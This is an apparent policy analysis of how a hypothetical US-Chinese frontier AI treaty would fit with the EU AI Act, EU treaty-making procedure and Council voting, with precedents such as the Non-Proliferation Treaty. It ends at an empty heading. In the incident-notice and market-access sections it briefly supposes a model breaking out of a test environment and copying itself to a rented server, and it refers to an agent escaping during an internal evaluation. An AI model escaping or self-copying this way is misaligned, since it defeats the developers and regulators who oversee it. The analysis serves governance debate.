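The AI part of the Commission's digital omnibus, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), dates from 8 July and took effect on 27 July. It postponed the rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. High-risk systems built into regulated products have until 2 August 2028, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports. From 2 December 2026, the amendment also bans AI systems that generate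 child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit images of people without their consent. It gave the AI Office a larger role in enforcement, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

The rules for general-purpose models stayed on schedule, as Pearce, a lawyer at K&L Gates, notes. A US-Chinese text would overlap with these rules, so we can infer little from the delay about how willing the EU would be to weaken them. The delay does show that the EU can rewrite parts of the Act within about two years of adopting it.

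### Floors and ceilings

Two texts with the same tests and thresholds could affect the EU very differently if one allowed stricter rules (a floor) and the other forbade them (a ceiling).

The AI Act itself contains both a floor and a ceiling. It sets a floor for workers, because member states may keep or introduce laws that protect them better when their employers use AI. On most other matters it sets a ceiling. A member state generally cannot add its own safety requirements for frontier models, since one purpose of the Act is to give companies a single set of rules across the EU. The EU therefore could not easily argue that ceilings are always wrong, but it could argue that its member states helped write the Act's ceiling and can vote to change it.

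The text in the table is hypothetical. Its clauses draw on the subjects of Bessent's dialogue with China, California's threshold and the stricter proposals for a treaty limiting training. The first six clauses are the same in both versions, and the seventh changes the rules from a minimum standard to a maximum.

| Hypothetical clause | If the text is a floor | If the text is a ceiling |
|---|---|---|
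| A US-Chinese committee lists the general-purpose models that could cause severe harm | Both lists apply | The Commission can no longer add models of its own |
| The committee presumes that a model belongs on the list above 10²⁶ training operations | Both thresholds apply | The EU must raise its threshold tenfold |
| Developers test listed models before release, at an institute in their own country | Developers can meet both duties | The EU must drop any additional tests |
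| Nobody trains a model with more than 10²⁸ operations without the committee's permission | The text adds a limit the Act lacks | The same, but the EU cannot set a lower limit later |
| Governments tell each other about serious incidents within 72 hours, including those during testing | The text adds notices the Act lacks | The EU may have to give up some of its own reports |
| Nobody passes on information exchanged under the text | One duty may have to give way | One duty may have to give way |
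| No party imposes stricter rules on listed models | Not included | Most of the Act's extra duties must give way |

#### Covered models and the threshold

A developer can comply with two lists of regulated models at once. Suppose a fairly small model turned out to be unusually good at designing pathogens. The Commission could place it under the Act's extra duties even if its training had used fewer than 10²⁵ operations and the US-Chinese committee had not listed it. If the US-Chinese rules were only a minimum, the developer would have to meet these duties in Europe. If they were also a maximum, the Commission would have to wait for the committee to act before imposing them.

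The committee might also list models that the Act does not cover, including military ones. The text would then add to EU law, though in a field where the member states hold most of the power. If the founders defined the covered models as "superintelligence", nobody could say in advance which models that meant, because the Act does not use the term. EU governments have already disputed the word in another text.

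The two thresholds would matter most for models that fall between them. A model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations is over the EU's threshold but under the hypothetical one. A ceiling would free its developer from the presumption in Europe, and probably from the extra duties that follow from it.

This conflict is smaller than the tenfold difference suggests. The Commission can raise the threshold itself through a delegated act, which takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects, and France and Germany have pressed it to do so. But the Act allows such a change only to keep up with technology, for example when better hardware makes large training runs routine, so the Commission would need a technical reason for the new figure, not just a wish to join a treaty. The Commission would also have to stop designating individual models below the threshold, which it has no comparable power to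 do.

#### Testing before release

Two rounds of testing would take a developer extra time and money but would not force it to break either set of rules. Many of the tests would probably be the same. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists the dangers that developers must address: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. The United States and China could plausibly agree to test for the first few. It is hard to imagine them agreeing on a test for threats to fundamental rights, and if the text set a ceiling, the EU would have to stop requiring one for listed models.

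The choice of tester would matter too. Virkkunen told the Portuguese journalists that developers of very capable models must use outside experts. Article 55 requires only evaluation and adversarial testing, and the more detailed expectations about outside evaluators come from the Code of Practice. Suppose the US-Chinese text had an American institute test every American model and a Chinese institute test every Chinese one. A European evaluator could still test the models if the text set a minimum standard, but if it set a maximum, the Commission might be left with a Chinese certificate that it could not check.

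Even if the text set only minimum standards, an order from a developer's home government could conflict with the AI Act. When Washington barred foreigners from Anthropic's newest models in June, the AI Office did not yet have its enforcement powers. It does now, so a similar order could leave a company facing an EU fine for refusing access and an American penalty for granting it. A treaty could resolve this conflict by guaranteeing access for evaluators, or make it worse by recognising the right of the United States and China to refuse access.

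#### Limits on training

The AI Act lets a company train a model of any size if it meets the duties that come with that size. A US-Chinese limit of 10²⁸ operations on training would add a restriction the Act lacks, but a developer could obey it without breaking any EU rule.

However, the EU would need a new law to apply the limit at home. The Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, so the Commission could not use it to stop Mistral, or a company renting a European gigafactory, from starting a training run above the limit. An authority in Europe would need the power to count operations during training and to shut the run down. The Act's closest provision requires developers to notify the Commission once they know they are developing one of the most advanced models.

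A ceiling would make little difference to this clause for now, because the EU has no lower limit to repeal, but it would prevent a future Parliament from adopting one.

#### Incident notices

The Act requires a company to report to the Commission, while the hypothetical text would require one government to inform another. A developer could meet the first duty while its home government met the second.

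The two texts would also cover different events. The Act defines a serious incident as a failure of an AI system that leads to death, to serious harm to health, property or the environment, to serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or to a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights. If a model broke out of a test environment in Hangzhou, copied itself to a rented server and did no damage before its developer shut it down, the US-Chinese text would require a notice, because it covers incidents during testing. Under the Act, the developer could argue that nothing serious had happened and that the model was not yet on the market. But the Act covers AI systems that unlawfully discriminate against people, which the United States and China would probably leave out of their text.

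If the clause set only a minimum, the EU would lose nothing and would gain warnings from the two countries where most of these accidents are likely to happen. This might be the most useful clause in the text for Europe, given how much the Commission still did not know in November. But Virkkunen also said that companies were sometimes unaware of what their agents were doing, and a government cannot warn others about accidents its own developers have missed.

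If the text set a ceiling and the founders treated reporting as a stricter rule, the EU might have to stop asking for reports about fundamental rights.

#### Secrecy

The secrecy clause could cause a conflict under either version, because a right to keep stricter rules does not let a government do what the clause forbids.

A narrow clause that only stopped the Commission from publishing what Washington or Beijing had told it in confidence would be harmless. The Act's own rules similarly protect trade secrets in the documents that developers hand over. A wider clause might forbid members from using a notice as evidence. If the Commission then learned from a notice that a model on sale in Europe had attacked a company elsewhere, it would have to establish this independently before it could act. It could probably do so by sending the developer a formal request for the same facts.

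The widest version would also bar developers from telling anyone outside the two founding governments. A company that received a request from the AI Office would then have to break either the text or EU law, and it could be fined up to 3% of its turnover for not answering. The founders might still want such a clause, because an accurate account of how a model escaped could help somebody repeat the attack.

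#### A ban on stricter rules

The last clause would weaken the Act most. For every listed model, the EU would have to suspend the duty to reduce risks that the text did not mention and the Commission's power to demand further safeguards or a recall. If the ban covered every kind of requirement, it would also remove duties that have little to do with catastrophic accidents. The Act requires all developers of general-purpose models to write technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. European publishers would then lose that summary for the largest models under an agreement about testing for cyberattacks.

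A ban that applied only to tests would do much less harm, because the EU would give up only the right to demand additional evaluations and would keep its copyright rules, incident reports and recall power. The Act's rules on particular uses of AI, such as its prohibition of social scoring, should also remain in force if the text dealt only with models. But if the ban were worded generally, developers would have good reason to argue that it covered more than tests.

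### Market access and development

One could object that most of this comparison is unnecessary because the two sets of rules would apply at different stages. The Act governs which models may enter the European market, while a treaty on frontier AI would govern how companies develop them. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* notes that the Act regulates only models that a developer places on the EU market and excludes those in research or prototyping before then. A company could follow the treaty while training a model and the Act when selling it.

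The objection is mostly right about a floor, and it explains why a floor with training limits would add to EU law more often than contradict it. But the line between the two stages is not that clear. Developers must notify the Commission about a qualifying model while still building it, and once a model is under the Act, they must assess the risks that came from its development. Virkkunen says the rules cover a model's whole life cycle. The Commission's 2024 questions and answers also discuss an exception for models that a company uses only internally, which does not extend to models with systemic risk.

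The Hugging Face attack, which began during an internal evaluation at OpenAI, has turned the problem into a legal dispute. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers contest whether the Act covers such incidents at all. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act applies once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market.

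The Act's wording gives the Commission only modest support. "Placing on the market" means supplying a model for the first time in the course of a commercial activity, and an agent that escapes has not been supplied to anyone. Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic* notes that the exclusion for testing does not cover tests in real-world conditions. However, this phrase normally refers to planned trials outside a laboratory. The Commission could also argue that some version of the models was already on sale in Europe, or that a developer's safety duties for its released models extend to how it tests their successors. Only the Court of Justice can settle the matter, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* acknowledges when discussing the Commission's guidelines.

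The Act and a US-Chinese text would cover some of the same accidents if the Commission is right, and a ceiling would then take away more of the EU's powers than the objection assumes. But if the lawyers are right that the EU has little authority over a model until somebody sells it, a treaty that covered testing would be worth more to Europe.

The objection also depends on the drafters leaving sales out of the text. A text about development could easily include a promise that any model that passes the agreed tests may be sold in every participating country, which American and Chinese companies would value highly. Suppose that a Chinese model passed its tests in Beijing and European users then found that it could disable hospital networks. The Commission could have the model recalled under the Act, but China could then complain that the EU had broken the agreement, and lawyers in Brussels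 would have to work out which obligation took precedence.

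## Who in the EU would have to agree

If the EU had joined such an agreement, its promise to admit the Chinese model would prevail over the AI Act. Under Article 216 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, one of the EU's two founding treaties, agreements that the EU concludes bind its institutions and member states. Policy Department A's *First appraisal of the EU-UK Trade and Cooperation Agreement* (2021), a study for the European Parliament, explains that the Court of Justice has inferred from this that such agreements also prevail over the EU's own acts. The AI Act is one of those acts. Parliament and the Council could not override the agreement by passing a newer law, so they would have to get it changed, suspend it or leave.

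The EU's founding treaties and its Charter of Fundamental Rights rank above any international agreement. In 2008 the EU's Court of Justice annulled an EU regulation that carried out United Nations sanctions, because the people whose assets it froze had no proper way to contest the decision. A US-Chinese text therefore could not take away Europeans' right to data protection or to a court hearing, though it could limit the Commission's power to recall a model.

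Companies could not always rely on the agreement in EU courts. The courts let a company invoke a treaty provision only if the provision is clear and unconditional and the nature of the treaty allows it, and they have mostly refused to let companies invoke World Trade Organization rules. A Chinese developer might therefore lose its case even if its government had a good complaint under the agreement.

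### From a finished text to ratification

Article 218 of the treaty, as consolidated by the European Union (2020), divides the work of joining among the Commission, the Council and Parliament. The Commission recommends talks, unless the agreement is mainly about foreign and security policy, in which case the High Representative, the EU's chief diplomat, does so. The Council then authorises the talks and can instruct the negotiator. A finished text would leave little to negotiate, but the EU might still want to discuss its voting rights or a reservation.

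The negotiator, normally the Commission, then proposes that the EU sign the agreement, and the Council authorises the signature. The Council can also decide to apply the agreement provisionally. The EU is permanently bound only after the Council adopts a decision to conclude the agreement, again on the negotiator's proposal, and the EU deposits its formal papers. If the signing period had already closed, the EU would accede after the Council's decision without signing.

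The Council usually needs Parliament's consent before it concludes an agreement. Consent is required in fields where Parliament and the Council legislate together, as they did for the AI Act, and for agreements that set up their own institutions or cost the EU a lot of money. EU treaty law also entitles Parliament to full information at every stage, but that would be of little use if the United States and China had drafted the text in private.

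The Council of Europe convention shows how long EU approval of an international agreement can take, even without a political crisis. The EU signed in September 2024, and the Commission proposed conclusion nine months later. Parliament took another nine months to consent, by 455 votes to 101 with 74 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* (2026). The Council of the EU needed only six more weeks. In an urgent case, Parliament and the Council of the EU can agree on a deadline for consent.

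A member state, Parliament, the Council or the Commission can also ask the Court of Justice whether a planned agreement is compatible with the EU's treaties. If the Court finds it incompatible, the EU cannot join unless the parties amend the agreement or the member states revise the treaties. In 2017 the Court objected to an agreement with Canada on airline passenger data, and the two sides went back to negotiate another. If the Court objected to a US-Chinese text, the EU would have to persuade both founders to reopen it. The Court might object if incident reports exposed personal data without safeguards, or if the founders' committee could give binding interpretations of EU law.

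Once the EU had joined, the Council would decide the EU's position whenever a treaty body was about to adopt a measure with legal effects, such as a new list of models. It could authorise the Commission in advance to approve changes that the agreement allows by a simplified procedure, which would suit a computing threshold that needs regular revision. It could also suspend the agreement on a proposal from the Commission or the High Representative, without Parliament's consent.

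### When the EU can join alone

The EU has only the powers that its members have given it, so who may join an agreement depends on what the agreement contains. In an opinion on a trade agreement with Singapore (Court of Justice of the EU, 2016), an Advocate General, one of the Court's independent advisers, first examined what the agreement covered and what it was for. She then asked whether each part fell within the powers of the EU alone or of the EU and its members together.

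Under Article 3(2) TFEU, the EU alone may conclude an agreement that could affect common EU rules or alter their scope. EU rules need only cover most of the same area as the agreement for this to apply. The principle dates from a 1971 judgment on lorry crews' working hours. *External relations of the European Union and its Member States* notes that the Lisbon Treaty of 2007 then listed the EU's exclusive powers for the first time.

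This is why no member state had to ratify the Council of Europe convention. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025) argued that the convention and the AI Act cover much the same ground and have much the same exemptions, and the Council agreed. But the Council of the EU's *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080* (2026) added that the Council would assess any future AI agreement on its own features, so governments have kept the right to argue for a different answer next time.

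They would have a strong argument if the text touched on national security. Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, the other founding treaty, makes national security the sole responsibility of each member state. In the same decision, the Council told the Commission not even to discuss national security activities at meetings of the convention's parties. An agreement that covers both EU powers and member state powers is called a mixed agreement, and the EU and its member states both have to ratify it.

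The EU would find it harder to claim exclusive power over limits on training, because the AI Act contains none. It might share that power with its members. In 2017 the Court of Justice accepted that the EU can use a shared power alone if there is a sufficient majority in the Council. But governments often prefer a mixed agreement, which the member states join alongside the EU, because it keeps their own seats and gives their parliaments a vote. Whether a cap on training needed 27 national ratifications could therefore be partly a political choice.

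### One agreement with two clauses

Suppose the US-Chinese text had only two clauses. The first requires developers to test commercial models before release. The second requires each party to let foreign inspectors count the AI chips in its military data centres.

| | Testing commercial models | Inspecting military computing |
|---|---|---|
| Existing EU rules | The AI Act's duty to evaluate models with systemic risk | None |
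| Who holds the power | Probably the EU alone | Each member state |
| Vote in the Council | Qualified majority | Unanimity, if the EU takes part at all |
| Parliamentary approval | European Parliament | National parliaments, where their constitutions require it |
| Who ratifies | The EU | Each member state that wants to take part |

If the United States and China put commercial testing and military inspections in separate treaties, the EU could join the first while its member states decided on the second. If a single treaty covered both and every party had to accept all of it, the EU could not promise inspections of French or Polish military sites, and France and Poland could not promise anything about commercial testing without the EU. France would probably be the most reluctant to accept inspections, since it is the only member state with nuclear weapons and would not want foreigners to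 see the computers that support them.

Mixed agreements can take years to ratify. In 2016 the parliament of Wallonia, a Belgian region of under four million people, held up the signature of the EU's trade agreement with Canada. Most of that agreement has applied provisionally since 2017, but several national parliaments had still not approved it years later.

One or two reluctant countries do not necessarily stop the EU from joining a treaty. It joined the Istanbul Convention on violence against women in 2023, although six member states had not ratified it. The Court had held two years earlier that the Council may wait for all the member states to agree but cannot make their agreement a legal condition for joining. The EU might likewise ratify the testing clause first. The United States and China would then have to decide whether to admit a member that had accepted only half of their treaty,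 and they might well refuse if they cared mainly about inspections.

A government might also argue that the first clause is a national matter. Mythos is a commercial model, but testing how well it breaks into computer networks produces information that intelligence agencies want to keep secret. The Court has held that a government cannot escape EU law merely by invoking national security, so this argument would probably not succeed for the whole clause. It could still start a long dispute about who should receive the test results.

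### The votes in the Council

The Council decides on most international agreements by qualified majority, according to the Council of the EU's *International agreements*. At least 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population, must vote in favour. An abstention counts as a vote against. At least four member states must oppose a decision to block it on population grounds, according to the Council of the EU's *Qualified majority*.

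Neither Germany nor France could therefore block an agreement alone. Germany has 18.47% of the EU's population and France 15.18%, according to the 2026 figures in the Council of the EU's *Council Decision (EU, Euratom) 2025/2427 amending the Council’s Rules of Procedure* (2025). Together they have 33.65%, which leaves the other 25 countries with 66.35%, just enough to approve the agreement. If Italy joined them, the opponents would have almost 47% of the population but would still lose, because blocking takes at least four countries.

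Germany, France, Denmark and Malta could block approval, since they have 35.1% of the EU's population and meet the four-country minimum. Any 13 countries could also block it, because approval needs 15 of the 27. The 13 smallest have less than 10% of the EU's population.

The Council sometimes approves a treaty over a large country's objection. In January 2026 it approved the signature of a trade agreement with Mercosur, a South American bloc, although France, Poland, Austria, Hungary and Ireland voted against and Belgium abstained. These six countries have 31.4% of the EU's population. Twelve days later, Parliament narrowly voted to ask the Court for an opinion on the agreement, so the Council's approval did not settle the matter.

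If an agreement covers a field in which the EU needs unanimity, as it does for most decisions on foreign and security policy, any one government, including Malta's, could stop the EU from joining. The Commission, when it is the negotiator, can also block an agreement less openly by withholding the proposal that the Council needs to conclude it.

### What Parliament and governments have said

Parliament would probably welcome a US-Chinese agreement on testing and incidents, since members from rival groups have asked for much of what it might contain. In Parliament's debate of 22 October, the Irish member Michael McNamara, who steered the 2026 amendment of the AI Act through Parliament, said that the EU had to start talking to those it disagreed with, including China. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green, proposed a "strategic AI restraint treaty" that would bind both the United States and China.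 Soares reports that Axel Voss, a German conservative, wanted international inspections, mandatory testing before release and incident notices.

But many of them want Europe to lead. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, proposed that the EU convene a forum with the United States, China and other technological powers. According to The Brussels Times' *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance*, Parliament adopted a resolution on 12 November by 405 votes to 133, with 60 abstentions. The resolution called for an international agreement modelled on nuclear non-proliferation, with the EU in a leading role. Rules already written by the United States and China would not offer that role. Some members might accept them anyway for safety's sake. But if the rules barred the EU from setting stricter ones, they would probably lose the support of most Greens and Socialists,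 who want more regulation.

China's part in the drafting could also lose the rules votes in Parliament. In a recommendation of 7 October, Parliament said that relations with Beijing had reached a "critical point" because of unfair economic practices and China's position on Russia's war in Ukraine. The vote was 454 to 86, with 110 abstentions. But members also supported dialogue with China on global challenges, peace and security, according to The Brussels Times' *EU confronts China's economic power as ties hit critical point over Ukraine*. The recommendation is not binding and does not mention a treaty written without Europe.

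No EU government appears to have said how it would vote on a US-Chinese text. At the Dublin meeting in November, António Costa stressed supervision and international cooperation, while Emmanuel Macron called for investment, faster decisions and access to computing power for European companies, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026). EU leaders will discuss AI again on 5 February 2027. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold in the AI Act, so they might not mind a treaty that covered fewer models. The Netherlands and Finland have signed both of the autumn's declarations on frontier AI, so they might be keener on a strict text.

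### Could a member state join without the EU?

A member state could join a purely military agreement by itself, because it has kept that power. It would need the EU's authorisation to accept the testing clause, as it would for any binding commitment in an area where the EU has exclusive power. The Commission can take a government that ignores this requirement to the EU's Court of Justice.

Even where the EU and its members share power, members have to act loyally towards the EU. In 2010 the Court ruled against Sweden for proposing on its own to add a chemical to an international list of pollutants while the EU was still working out a common position. A member state that asked a US-Chinese committee to list another AI model could breach the same duty.

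The EU sometimes authorises its member states to join a treaty. The Arms Trade Treaty is open only to states, so in 2014 the Council authorised EU countries to ratify the parts that fell under EU powers. The Council has prepared a similar solution for the Council of Europe convention. The EU wants 27 votes in the body that oversees the convention, one for each member state. If it cannot get them, the Commission is to propose that the member states join alongside the EU. If the US-Chinese text admitted only states, or gave the EU a single vote, European governments would have good reason to ask for authorisation to join too.

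### If the text is not binding

Washington and Beijing might find a declaration easier to agree on than a treaty. Article 218 does not apply to non-binding texts, so the European Parliament would have no vote and national parliaments would not need to ratify it. But the Commission could not sign for the EU on its own.

The Court of Justice of the EU settled this in *Council v Commission* (2016). In 2013 the Commission had signed a non-binding text under which Switzerland would pay 45 million Swiss francs to support Croatia after it joined the EU. The Council had asked the Commission to negotiate and did not object to the result, but it had not approved the signature. The Council sued, with the support of ten member states. The Commission argued that it had only carried out a policy the Council had already set.

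The judges sided with the Council. They reasoned that nobody can know at the start of talks what the negotiated text will contain, so the Council must judge at the end whether the text still serves the EU's interests. They annulled the Commission's decision but kept its effects in place until a new decision replaced it, because a plain annulment might have seriously harmed the EU's relations with Switzerland.

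In *Case before the Court of Justice of the European Union* (2016), the Council of the EU's lawyers read the judgment broadly. They think the Council must authorise both opening talks on a non-binding text and signing it, whether it has two parties or many. They also apply the rule when a text names only the Commission as signatory but its content involves the EU as a whole. It is less clear whether the rule covers a political appeal such as the Call for Control, which von der Leyen signed but which consists mostly of requests for others to act.

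Judging by the timetable in New Delhi, the Council can approve a declaration within days if governments want it to, so the EU could endorse a US-Chinese declaration long before it could ratify a treaty. A declaration would leave the AI Act fully in force, and developers could not use the declaration in court to overturn a recall.

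## How Europe has treated texts drafted by others

European governments have usually joined international texts that other powers wrote, sometimes years later. They have won real changes mainly when the drafters needed their signatures. The closest precedent for a US-Chinese text is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which the United States and the Soviet Union drafted together. Five European countries refused to ratify it until they secured a role for their own nuclear inspectors. Europe got much less in later disputes over aviation emissions, climate targets and AI supply chains.

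| Text | Who drafted it | What Europeans objected to | What changed | Did they join? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | The United States and the Soviet Union | Global inspectors might displace Europe's own | States may arrange inspections as a group | Five countries in 1975, France in 1992 |
| Copenhagen Accord, 2009 | The United States, China, India, Brazil and South Africa settled the final version | It had no binding targets | Nothing | Yes, within six weeks |
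| Global aviation scheme, 2016 | Members of the UN's aviation agency, after the United States and China had resisted an EU charge | It was weaker than EU law and might replace it | The EU kept its charge on flights within Europe | Yes, with reservations |
| Pax Silica Declaration, December 2025 | The United States | It might divide the member states or limit EU rules | Apparently nothing in the text | Yes, in June 2026 |
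| San Francisco Declaration, November 2026 | The United States | Vague definitions, the term "super intelligence" and pressure on EU rules | A footnote on the term | Not at the ceremony, and no later signature seems to be public |

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The treaty lets countries that had exploded a nuclear weapon before 1967 keep their weapons, but forbids them to help others get any. All other parties promise never to acquire nuclear weapons, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that they do not divert nuclear material from power stations and laboratories to make them.

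Officially, a committee of 18 countries negotiated the treaty in Geneva, but its American and Soviet co-chairs settled the hardest points between themselves. By the end of 1966 they had broadly agreed how to word the ban on passing nuclear weapons to others. By then the United States had largely given up its plan for a NATO fleet of nuclear-armed ships with crews from several countries, including West Germany.

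The European Atomic Energy Community, or Euratom, then had six members: Belgium, France, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and West Germany. France had nuclear weapons, so only the other five would have to accept inspections. Italy was the only one of the five with a seat on the Geneva committee. West Germany, which worried Moscow most, had to make its case through NATO and in Washington. In February 1967 its chancellor, Kurt Georg Kiesinger, complained of "atomic complicity" between the superpowers. Franz Josef Strauss, his finance minister, compared the treaty to the Treaty of Versailles, which the victors of the First World War had imposed on Germany.

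#### The blank article

On 24 August 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical drafts to the committee. Both left Article III, on inspections, blank because the two governments could not agree on what to do about Euratom.

Euratom began its own inspections soon after its founding treaty took effect in 1958. Its inspectors could at any time visit any civilian site that held nuclear material and ask to see the site's records. They checked that companies used the material for its declared purpose. The Soviet Union did not trust this system because it amounted to America's allies inspecting one another. It wanted the IAEA, to which it belonged, to inspect every country without nuclear weapons.

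The five governments had several reasons to resist. They feared that the IAEA would replace Euratom's inspectors, who were among the first officials of any common European institution with the power to enter a factory. They also thought that inspectors from communist countries might steal industrial secrets. Finally, France would be exempt, so a German or Belgian fuel plant would have to admit foreign inspectors while its French competitor in the same common market would not.

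Early in 1967 the United States proposed a compromise that would give Euratom about three years to reach an arrangement with the IAEA, after which IAEA inspections would apply in any case. The Europeans called this a guillotine clause. It would have given the IAEA, and the Soviet Union as one of its leading members, a strong reason to wait out the three years.

The final wording appeared on 18 January 1968, when the two powers submitted new identical drafts with Article III filled in. Countries without nuclear weapons must conclude an inspection agreement with the IAEA, but they may do so "either individually or together with other States". The treaty does not mention Euratom. William Foster, the chief American negotiator, told the committee that Washington understood the clause to let the IAEA make an agreement with another international organisation to which the countries belonged. He said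 the IAEA should use that organisation's existing records and inspections where it could, but still had to be able to satisfy itself that nobody had diverted any material.

Moscow could say that every country would answer to the IAEA, and the Europeans could say that Euratom would survive. The wording did not settle how much of the work each inspectorate would do, so the five governments still had that to negotiate after the treaty was finished.

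#### Other concessions

The Europeans and other governments also won a few smaller changes. Italy objected to a treaty of unlimited duration, and the drafters agreed to an initial term of 25 years, which the parties extended indefinitely in 1995. In December 1967 the United States and Britain offered to accept IAEA inspections at their own non-military sites, which partly answered the complaint that only other countries' industries would be open to inspectors. The Soviet Union did not make a similar offer until the 1980s. Washington also assured its allies that a future federal European state could inherit French or British nuclear weapons.

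However, the nuclear powers kept control of later changes. An amendment needs approval from a majority of all parties, including every nuclear-weapon state in the treaty.

#### Signing without ratifying

The five countries signed between August 1968 and November 1969, but said they would ratify only after Euratom and the IAEA reached a satisfactory agreement. West Germany signed last. Kiesinger's coalition had been divided over the treaty, but his successor, Willy Brandt, signed it within weeks of taking office.

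The treaty took effect in March 1970 without any of the five, so they could not stop it by waiting. They also had a reason to join eventually, because Euratom's members bought much of their enriched uranium from the United States, and the treaty forbids its members to supply nuclear material to countries without nuclear weapons unless the IAEA can inspect it.

In 1970 the IAEA set up a committee to write a standard inspection agreement, and European governments used it to limit what inspectors could do. They drew on a method developed by Wolf Häfele's team at the Karlsruhe nuclear centre in West Germany, which followed material through a plant by measuring it at a few strategic points, so inspectors would not need to move around the rest of the plant. The treaty's preamble already endorsed this idea, and the committee made it part of the standard agreement. The method probably did more to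 calm fears of industrial spying than a promise of secrecy could have.

Euratom and its members without nuclear weapons, which by then included Denmark and Ireland, signed their agreement with the IAEA on 5 April 1973. Under the agreement, Euratom would continue to inspect plants and keep accounts of their nuclear material, while the IAEA would check Euratom's findings and could take its own measurements. The two would inspect at the same time where possible, and IAEA inspectors would often observe Euratom's inspectors.

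Belgium, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and West Germany ratified the treaty together on 2 May 1975, three days before its first review conference opened and almost eight years after the draft with the blank article. The inspection agreement did not take effect until February 1977, and the two inspectorates then spent years working out who should do what at particular plants. In 1992 they agreed on a new division of labour to reduce duplicated work.

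#### France

Under Charles de Gaulle, France left its seat on the Geneva disarmament committee empty and refused to sign the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, although it said it would behave like the countries that joined. Because France had tested its first weapon in 1960, the treaty would have recognised it as a nuclear power and required no inspections. France objected because two superpowers had written the text to limit what other countries could do. It acceded in August 1992, a few months after China and 24 years after the treaty opened for signature.

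European countries therefore responded differently to the same text, depending on their position and how they understood independence. They could do so because each country decided separately whether to join the treaty. The EU would probably join a text on commercial AI models for all its members, so France could not stay out of it in the same way.

#### How far the precedent holds

This case shows that two rival powers can accommodate a European institution without rewriting their treaty. Seven words in one article let Euratom keep its inspectors, though working out the details took another five years. A US-Chinese text could perhaps give the EU's AI Office a similar role.

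But the Europeans of 1967 were in a much stronger position than the EU would be. West Germany had the industry and expertise to build nuclear weapons, and preventing that was probably Moscow's main reason for wanting the treaty, so a treaty without West Germany would have been worth little to the Soviet Union. The United States and China have nearly all the frontier AI developers, so an agreement between them would be worth a good deal to both even if Europe stayed out.

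One of the drafters, the United States, was also on Europe's side. It had helped to set up Euratom, had agreed to rely on Euratom's inspections for the uranium it sold to members, and consulted its NATO allies during the negotiations. Today the American government considers the AI Act a burden on its companies, so it would have little reason to defend the AI Office against China. The two governments might even both object to European officials testing their countries' models.

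Europe's role in inspections would also be reversed. When the IAEA sought to inspect European plants, European governments could refuse entry until they had the terms they wanted. Under a treaty on frontier AI, the important inspections would take place in the United States and China, and Europe would be asking for access.

The timing was also better for Europe then, because European governments made their main objection while Article III was still blank. The two powers spent five months filling it with terms those governments could accept. If Washington and Beijing presented a complete text, Europe would have to persuade them to reopen it. Euratom had also been carrying out inspections for almost a decade by 1967, while the AI Office has had enforcement powers only since August 2026.

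The five countries' decision to sign first and ratify later might be easier to copy. It let them show that they supported the treaty's aim while making clear to the IAEA what they still needed. The EU could do the same with a US-Chinese text if the United States and China wanted it to join enough to keep negotiating.

### The Copenhagen Accord

At the Copenhagen climate conference in December 2009, the EU wanted a binding treaty with a goal of halving the world's emissions by 2050. European leaders helped draft a compromise, but US President Barack Obama settled the final version with the leaders of China, India, Brazil and South Africa, with no European in the room. That version dropped the long-term targets and had each country simply list what it intended to do. José Manuel Barroso, then president of the Commission, was openly disappointed, but the EU accepted the accord that night and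 formally submitted its own target at the end of January 2010. The EU gave up little by joining, because the accord was not binding and did not prevent it from setting stricter targets for itself. The case is therefore a fair guide to how the EU would treat a weak US-Chinese declaration, but not to how it would treat a treaty that would limit EU law. The EU later had more success when it worked with small island states and other vulnerable countries to get new negotiations on a legal agreement, which led to the Paris Agreement in 2015, six years after Copenhagen.

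### Aviation emissions

In the aviation dispute, the EU wrote the rules first, and the United States and China refused to accept them. The dispute is therefore a better test of what the EU does with its own law when both powers oppose it.

From January 2012, EU law required every airline that used a European airport to hold a permit for each tonne of carbon dioxide it emitted. The requirement covered the whole journey, so an American airline flying from San Francisco to London would need permits for its emissions over Nevada. Airlines would receive most permits free, and the Commission expected the scheme to add at most about €12 to the price of a long-haul ticket. The EU would also exempt flights arriving from a country that had taken equivalent measures.

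American airlines sued, and in December 2011 the Court of Justice upheld the law, reasoning that the EU may set conditions for airlines that choose to land on its territory, even if part of the pollution happens elsewhere. The ruling did not help the EU much. In February 2012 China forbade its airlines to take part without government permission, and more than 20 countries, including the United States, China, India and Russia, met in Moscow to agree on possible countermeasures. The US Congress passed a law allowing the transport secretary to forbid American airlines to comply, so an airline could have faced a fine in Europe for obeying its own government.

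Commercial pressure was the most effective. China held up orders for Airbus aircraft, and Airbus and several European airlines wrote to the leaders of Britain, France, Germany and Spain, where Airbus has its factories, warning of lost sales and jobs. In November 2012, before any airline had to hand over permits for that year, the Commission proposed to "stop the clock" for flights to and from other continents. The EU presented the pause as a way to give the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency, time to agree on a global scheme. When ICAO promised one for 2016, the EU extended the pause and continued to charge only for flights within Europe.

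#### A weaker global scheme

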